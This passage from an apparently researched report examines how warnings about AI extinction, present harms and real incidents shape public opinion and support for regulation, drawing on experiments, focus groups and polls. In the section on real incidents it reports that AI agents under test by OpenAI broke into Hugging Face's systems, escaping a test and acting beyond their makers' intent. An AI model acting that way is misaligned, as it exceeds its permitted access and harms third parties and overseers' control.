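Researchers could test this by showing a warning to half of the participants, and showing half of the warned group and half of the unwarned group evidence that a particular law would work. If that evidence doubled the effect of the warning, from about 0.21 to 0.43 standard deviations as in the health research, the experiment would need about 2,600 participants to detect the difference reliably, more than twice as many as Roniger had.

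The best mixture of fear and reassurance may also depend on the policy. Believing that regulation would work increased support for a regulator, but people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Campaigners who convince people that safety work is going well may therefore increase support for regulating AI but reduce support for pausing it.

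## Which AI dangers a message should stress

Campaigners who want governments to regulate AI can warn that it might cause human extinction, or they can talk about harms that people already see, such as biased decisions, faked videos and lost jobs. Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Others say it gets hardly any attention, because people respond only to dangers close to their own lives.

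These objections are hard to reconcile, because a message can't distract people who ignore it. Both could be right if talk of extinction held the attention of officials and journalists but didn't interest the wider public.

### The distraction hypothesis

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. The magazine Noema published an essay arguing that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from more pressing problems, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The journal *Nature* took a similar view in an editorial, adding that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening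 the case for regulating them.

Price (2024) responded to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that people can care about both kinds of risk and that good regulation has to deal with both. Price also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is a reason to take extinction seriously, but it doesn't settle whether doing so takes attention or resources away from other concerns. Price accepts that time and money are limited and that somebody has to allocate them.

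Some people who think extinction gets too much attention still take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, accepts that these risks matter but argues that superintelligence gets too much attention when highly capable models already need governing.

Distraction could affect individual readers or institutions. A reader might care less about biased hiring software after hearing about extinction. Or every reader might care as much as before, while a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing on AI discussing superintelligence. Experiments on the public can show only the effect on readers.

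### Whether worries compete

The idea that one worry displaces another predates the dispute about AI. As *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* explains, the psychologist Elke Weber coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 2006. The hypothesis is that people can handle only so many bad things at a time, so when concern about one issue rises, concern about another should fall. If so, a campaign that made people more afraid of extinction would make them less worried about bias or surveillance.

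The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether a new worry displaces existing ones, because a major new worry arrived within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants saw climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. The survey can't rule out that concern would have risen without the pandemic.

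Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. People may therefore have a limited supply of attention but not of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

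Salience is finite by definition, because it is a ranking. Suppose climate change is someone's biggest worry, and she rates it 8 out of 10. If a pandemic arrives and she rates it 9, climate change drops to second place, though she worries about it as much as before. Asking her to name the most important problem would show that the pandemic had displaced climate change, but asking her to rate each problem would not.

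Worries about two dangers from the same technology may also interact differently from worries about a virus and climate change. *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* points out that hardly anyone tells people to stop worrying about sport or fashion so they can worry about the climate. It suggests that related topics can be substitutes, where concern about one reduces concern about the other, or complements, where concern about both rises together. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control could decide that bias is trivial by comparison, or could decide that AI companies are careless and worry more about everything they make.

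### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 from the United States.

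A control group saw no headlines. The other groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-values correct for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

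| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
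| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. On the five-point scale, the increase was equal to six or seven points out of 100. On the ten-point scale, it was about half as large and no longer significant after adjustment.

Reading about existential risk did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read about it rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is consistent with one worry reinforcing the other.

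One result suggested that existential headlines might distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, readers of these headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Perhaps a biased loan decision looks smaller next to extinction. But the same readers leaned toward thinking immediate harms more likely. If both ratings started at 7 out of 10, likelihood multiplied by impact would fall only from 49 to about 48. The third study, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, found no fall in perceived impact. Averaging the two studies roughly gives a fall of less than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, which could be due to chance.

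Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. That is odd if they took extinction literally. They may have rated both near the top of a scale too limited to show the difference between a very serious harm and the end of humanity.

The article does not report whether the headlines changed support for policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition for responsible AI development in the first study and added questions about AI governance in the second, but the published results cover only perceived risks. They also asked participants to rank the risks. The rankings would better test whether extinction makes other harms less salient, but the article omits them too.

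Surveys are also poorly suited to detecting whether dangers compete for attention. A survey asks participants about each danger directly, so they give their full attention for a few seconds even to a danger they would have forgotten at home. If Sisco and colleagues are right that attention is the scarce resource, the experiments would miss most of the competition.

### News coverage, funding and laws

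Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but they do not show whether it affects political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. Critics of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test AI models for safety, complained of this kind of distraction, saying that such bills steered American policy debate toward speculative threats.

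*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms, and concludes that the argument is largely unsupported. It reports that attention to those harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has spread, and has sometimes grown.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. ChatGPT's release drew attention to almost everything about AI, so even if attention to bias grew, talk of extinction could have slowed that growth. To settle the question, researchers would need something like a comparison between otherwise similar legislatures that heard a lot about extinction and ones that heard little, and nobody seems to have made one.

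### The 18-message test

Trippenbach and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that warnings about extinction don't hold the public's attention. They cite psychology and Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" remained rare after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what people care about.

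In October 2025 they also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. They used a technique called maximum difference scaling, which works as follows:

1. The participant sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. She picks the most and the least compelling of the four. The researchers wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.
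3. She does this 15 times, so she sees each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers score each message by how often people picked it as best or worst. A score of zero means that the two were about equally common.

Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

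This method ranks messages by appeal and doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. If the jobs messages raised support for a safety law by ten points, the ranking could be the same whether the extinction messages raised it by eight or lowered it by eight. The test can't distinguish these cases because every participant saw a message.

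People may also find a message compelling because they already agree with it. A father who has worried for months about his daughter's chatbot might choose a message about children every time without becoming more worried or more likely to write to his representative.

The ranking also depends on the wording, since each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt reality, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero. The ranking depends on which themes were tested as well. When Clearer Thinking had Americans rate 16 concerns about AI, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and none of these was among the six themes.

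Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, want to build public pressure for regulation. That gives them a reason to find out which messages work, and they take existential risk seriously themselves. But they had already argued against extinction messages on psychological grounds, and they present the test as validating that argument, so the result would be more convincing if a team with no stake in the strategy repeated the test.

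### One sentence or a whole article

Several survey experiments have tested whether a text changes opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* gave some participants a sentence about AI improving lives and others a sentence warning that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

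Longer texts seem to change opinions more. In a May 2024 experiment, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others an equally long one on its risks. The risk article covered only everyday subjects, such as surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how much each article changed the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

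| Outcome | Article on risks | Article on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | No significant change |

Support for regulation rose by the equivalent of 3.5 points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested negative messages about AI's electricity use. In both experiments, beliefs moved several times as far as support for regulation. Participants were asked how important it was for the government to regulate AI, but no law was named, so their answers are a loose measure of policy support.

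The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the article groups lost about a third of their members, and those who remained may have been more interested in AI than the control group was. This difference could have inflated or hidden part of the effect.

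FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments in which 7,867 US adults read either one of 32 short texts or no text. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, wrote the texts mainly about biased data, fairness and corporate power. None of the texts mentioned extinction, so the experiments can show which ways of talking about bias work best, but not whether bias is a better subject than extinction.

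In one comparison, a text on how AI results "echo" society's biases led to a 1.75% increase in agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. A version that also mentioned powerful interests led to a 6.5% increase. Texts explaining that people take part in every stage of AI's development led to a drop of about 4% to 6% in the belief that AI doesn't need humans.

The institute also asked about policies, including data audits and a federal AI department, but it charts results only for how people understand AI. With 32 texts and at least three outcomes, about five comparisons would be significant by chance alone. The results are also older than their publication date suggests. The institute gives conflicting dates for the research, all between 2022 and 2024, and the texts describe AI as a process for finding patterns in data, which would hardly bring to mind the agents of 2026.

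The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages on jobs and children did better when they stressed risk. This is compatible with the FrameWorks advice, because a campaigner can stress a risk and still say that a law would prevent it.

### An hour on extinction at Harvard

None of these texts contained a full argument that AI could cause extinction, but the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

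*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents didn't change their answer.

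Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, and by three points among the 32 who said they had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterwards, and two gave a lower one. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have been more likely to say they had known little.

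The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and some may have left because the talk didn't convince them. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree, even though the poll was anonymous.

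The survey measured views on priorities but not on any law. Before the event, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

The Harvard survey's priority question used the exact words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which pollsters have also put to other groups. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement in 2024, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. An earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

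Rethink Priorities asked another 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement on AI, and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
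| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement invites the most common objection by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many respondents said AI was not as bad as either, and others said climate change was more urgent. Some of them might still support an AI safety law. Rethink Priorities suggests testing whether a message does better without the comparison.

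The respondents who said that AI was not yet a threat come closest to the neglect of distant dangers that the argument from misperceived risk describes. Many of them seemed to think that nobody needs to worry about AI today if it can't cause extinction today. One remarked that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. But this group made up only about 7% of everyone surveyed. Even fewer people mentioned science fiction, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that Hollywood has made an AI takeover hard to take seriously.

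In Rethink Priorities' analysis of people who rejected the statement, younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%). In the message test, though, the youngest adults responded more favourably to extinction messages than most other groups did. The results are compatible because the message test included everyone, not only people who rejected the statement, and compared extinction only with other dangers from AI.

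The explanations people give may not be the causes of their views. Someone who dislikes the statement for a reason she can't put into words may give the first objection that comes to mind, and answering it would not change her mind. The survey also dates from 2023, in the months after ChatGPT became popular, and respondents who thought AI too crude to be dangerous then have since had reason to reconsider.

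### Popular messages and persuasive ones

The headline experiments and the message test produced similar findings about what concerns people now. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and Trippenbach and colleagues' participants preferred messages about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss warnings about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants came to see AI as more dangerous after reading about it, as did readers of Roniger's fearful article.

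Messages about jobs have nearly the opposite record. They did best in the message test, but Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of job losses did not change people's policy preferences, and Zhang's earlier experiments on automation didn't increase support for helping workers either. People in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the risk as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which may explain these results. But Menon and Zhang asked about measures such as a basic income, so a message about jobs might still win support for safety tests.

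A message about one danger might also make another harder to explain. The FrameWorks texts say that AI depends on people at every stage, which helps to show where bias comes from. But some people rejected the extinction statement because they thought AI would always depend on people. A campaign that spread this idea could make a loss of control seem less plausible, which would be the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. The institute did not test for this.

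An experiment could compare the messages fairly by randomly assigning people to read about jobs, children, bias or extinction, or to read no message, and then asking everyone about the same laws. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two messages.

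The choice of laws would matter as much as the choice of messages. A message about harm to children might win a lot of support for age limits on chatbots, but those limits would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over such harm will lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks, but they accept that governments might stop at age limits.

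## What a real incident does to opinion

Messages about losing control of AI have mostly had to describe something that might happen one day. A real incident gives people an example to remember, and gives journalists and politicians a reason to discuss the danger now.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. More English words have K as their third letter than as their first, but Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to think the opposite, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Similarly, someone who has just watched news of a plane crash may overestimate the risk of flying, and someone who has never heard of an AI system escaping control may think it almost impossible.

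A focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a policy problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland adds that it must be rare, must cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and must become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. An event can make a danger easier to recall without being a focusing event, as when a burglary makes the woman next door think burglary is more likely but doesn't lead to a debate in parliament.

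Slow-building and exponential dangers tend to produce memorable examples late, if at all. A slow-building danger has no single moment for the news to report, and the early harm from an exponential danger is too small to notice. Suppose the total harm doubles every year and reaches about 1,000 units in year ten. If journalists ignore it until it passes 100 units, their first stories appear in year seven, and the harm still grows eightfold over the next three years. When a danger is unprecedented, people have only fiction to recall, and no one would be left to learn from human extinction. People can learn only from smaller incidents that resemble the danger.

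### The break-in and the focus groups

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. A researcher resigned from Anthropic that month over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

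The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk that summer and was able to use the break-in. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to each passage of a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

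The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of the break-in became public, and Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now found catastrophic risk plausible.

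The leaders' warnings may have failed with conservatives because people are less convinced by a warning when they distrust the person giving it. In a mid-September *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts Altman can still accept that the break-in happened, particularly since OpenAI admitted it.

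The tests are weak evidence of how much the break-in itself mattered, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Engagious calls the persuasive effect of the break-in "sizable" but gives no scores or group sizes. It did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it ran the rounds weeks apart. Focus group members also hear one another, so one horrified participant can sway the rest.

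The tests also don't show that the availability heuristic was at work. Most participants were learning for the first time that AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company. That is new evidence about what AI can do, and anyone might reasonably become more worried because of it. To isolate the heuristic, researchers could recruit people who already knew about the break-in and remind a random half of them about it. If the reminded half rated a catastrophe as more likely, the reminder would have worked by bringing the example to mind, since it told them nothing new.

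Fiction may have helped as well. Participants in the second round mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such films make an AI takeover hard to take seriously, but people in these groups still found the risk plausible. A film might make a warning sound silly when nothing like it has happened, but help people understand a real incident.

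In the first round, participants supported six proposed regulatory measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The account of the break-in therefore seems to have changed how people saw the danger more than whether they wanted regulation.

### Questions asked in the same words

Polls with different wording can seem to show large changes in opinion that never happened. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the *Politico* poll in September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Someone can see a moderate risk of extinction without thinking it likely, so these results don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer.

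Two other polls seem to show worry falling, but they came from different organisations, and the answers a poll offers can matter as much as its question. In May, 71% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI and found that many people take a middle answer when they can, including 37% in one survey.

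Three pollsters repeated a question in the same words at useful times:

- Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited.
- Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).
- Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society.

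| Pollster and answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | Neither the break-in nor the September warnings |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Both |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The warnings |

All of these changes could be due to chance. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the margin on the change between them is about four points, which is larger than the three-point rise, although 39% was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. Quinnipiac's figure fell slightly. Its question is also a poor measure of an incident's effect, because a person could be frightened of rogue agents and still expect AI to do her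 more good than harm at work.

Pew's larger autumn survey, which 5,273 adults answered between 12 and 18 October, did find a change. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more Americans than before worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative views of AI's future effect on the environment and on school education also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults.

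The break-in could have contributed to the worry about speed, but it is hard to see why a break-in at a technology company would make people more pessimistic about schools. Data centres and pupils' use of chatbots are more obvious causes.

Opinion of AI had also been getting worse before July. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, published in late July, reports that more people than in past years believed AI did more harm than good. Its interviews probably took place before most people had heard of the break-in. So part of any rise in concern between spring and autumn would have happened without the break-in.

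Researchers can allow for an existing trend if they measured opinion at least twice before the event. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides two such measurements, as the centre put the same questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. If it repeated the survey, it could check whether opinion had changed faster since the break-in than during the spring.

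### Separating the break-in from the warnings

The August and September Reuters/Ipsos polls come closest to isolating the effect of the warnings, because the break-in had already happened by August. But people react to an event when they hear about it, which may be weeks later, and most of Engagious's participants still did not know about the break-in in August. By Birkland's definition, it was not yet a focusing event, because policymakers and AI companies knew about it well before much of the public did.

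The warnings seem to have reached more people. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight. But stories about the warnings could also mention the break-in, as Reuters did in reporting its own poll. If someone first heard about the break-in that way, any resulting change in their opinion would look like an effect of the warnings. So even a clear rise between August and September could be partly a delayed effect of the break-in.

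Although the national figures barely moved, the break-in could still have persuaded many of the people who heard about it. Suppose 30% of adults had learned about it by the time of a poll, and it turned a tenth of them against AI. National opinion would move by only three points, which a poll of about 1,300 people could easily miss. In a focus group, by contrast, everyone hears the whole story.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests a faster change than Quinnipiac or Reuters and Ipsos found. YouGov polled between 18 and 21 September, after both the break-in and the warnings, so the timing does not help separate their effects.

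Even after the break-in, Quinnipiac found that 52% of people were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Many worry about both, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will harm people by acting on their own. These figures describe opinion only after the summer's events, so they don't show whether a smaller share feared autonomous agents in June.

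### How long concern lasts

YouGov has asked the same question about extinction since 2023, and the responses show how concern can fade and return. In April 2023, soon after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The share fell to 43% in November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs).

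Concern had fallen by ten points in about twenty months, while AI became more capable. YouGov found that it rose again during 2025, before any incident like the break-in had happened. People can therefore become more worried about extinction without such an incident, which is another reason not to attribute every rise in 2026 to the break-in.

The April 2023 concern followed warnings, but a real accident might have a more lasting effect. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Earlier that month, Gallup had found that 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy. A year later it found the same share, so any drop in support after the accident had not lasted. But in Japan, where more than 100,000 people left their homes, most polls over about the next decade found more people against restarting idle reactors than in favour.

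For most Americans, the Hugging Face break-in was more like Fukushima seen from abroad. It harmed a company that few of them had dealt with, and nobody had to leave home. If the comparison holds, any extra worry would fade within a year or so unless something renewed it. But similar AI incidents could happen much more often than serious reactor accidents, which have been years or even decades apart, because companies now run large numbers of AI agents. Each incident might revive concern, or people might get used to them, as they do to unusual weather.

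### Attitudes formed before the danger was visible

Some writers on AI safety think polls taken so far are weak evidence of how people would react to much more capable AI. They believe most respondents are picturing a chatbot that answers questions and has no lasting goals, and might feel very differently about a system that pursued its own aims for weeks and acted in the world without being asked. They also point out that attitudes to COVID-19 changed within weeks, as a few alarmed people cited the evidence to everyone they knew.

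The dial tests give this view some support. Participants in the July round tended to treat catastrophic risk as conjecture. Those in the August round heard about the break-in, which involved agents acting in ways their makers had not intended, and found catastrophic risk plausible. A poll taken in June could not have shown how people would respond to such a story.

The objection is that people interpret new events using the attitudes and loyalties they already have. Americans' belief in climate change fell for a time around 2009, even as the scientific evidence grew stronger, because the subject had come to divide the parties. If attitudes to AI also divide by party, one voter may see the next incident as proof of danger and another may see it as an excuse for more bureaucracy. People's earlier opinions would then predict their reactions quite well.

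By September 2026, the parties already differed, though by how much depended on the question:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Anadolu Agency) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |

The gap was smallest on the most extreme danger, that AI could destroy humanity. President Trump had played down this fear, but most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of it. Conservatives in the focus groups also found the account of the break-in convincing. They probably would not have if distrust of AI warnings were already part of their political identity.

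Neither party seems to have an advantage on AI so far. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job of handling AI and 21% trusted the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. An incident that happens while voters are this undecided may change minds in both parties.

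## From worry to policy support and political priority

An incident may make people more worried about AI, but it will lead to stricter regulation only if the worry turns into support for particular laws and politicians act on that support. Voters may also have to care enough about those laws to judge politicians by them.

### Perceived risk and support for regulation

People who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with national averages ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

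Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, and among those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. Left–right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not preregister this analysis, which shows only correlations.

Their measure of perceived risk was also broad. Participants rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so someone who finds AI useless could score as high as someone who fears extinction. The study measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which isn't the same as party loyalty. That may be why ideology made no difference in this study, while American Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether AI is developing too quickly.

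The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposed regulations covering AI at work, in policing and in war, and for each pair chose one regulation and rated both. For example, one might aim to protect people's safety through international rules written by governments, and the other to promote innovation through national rules written by technology companies. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

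A proposal's aim affected participants' choices most. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about three percentage points each. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

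People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety by a wider margin, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted in advance. But the researchers randomised the features of the proposals, not people's views of AI, so this is another correlation. Every option was a form of regulation, so the choices can't show how many people would prefer no regulation.

To show that perceived risk causes policy support, researchers have to change how much risk people perceive. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of AI doing the main tasks of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for redistribution. Menon and Zhang's more general forecasts of job losses did not change policy preferences. Workers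 whose own jobs are threatened may see restraining AI as a more natural response than redistribution.

An experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that a warning can raise support without raising perceived personal risk. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician warned that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The warning raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but it did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. They may have become more worried about other workers, or they may have liked the statement's promise to protect workers.

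### Support from people who aren't afraid

Participants in Engagious's focus groups supported six regulatory measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A national Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 also suggests that support extends beyond people with that fear. It found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, while 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

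Even if every concerned person supported the standards, they would account for only 73 of the 86 percentage points of support. The other 13 must come from the 27% who were not concerned or gave no answer, so at least 48% of that group must support the standards. If only 90% of concerned people supported them, 75% of the others would have to as well.

Most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies, and this distrust could explain some of the support. A person can doubt that AI will kill anyone and still not want its makers to inspect their own products. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't find more support for regulation among people who distrusted technology companies, as they should have if distrust were the main reason for it. Those people did have a stronger preference for rules written by governments. Distrust may therefore affect whom people want in charge more than whether they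 want rules.

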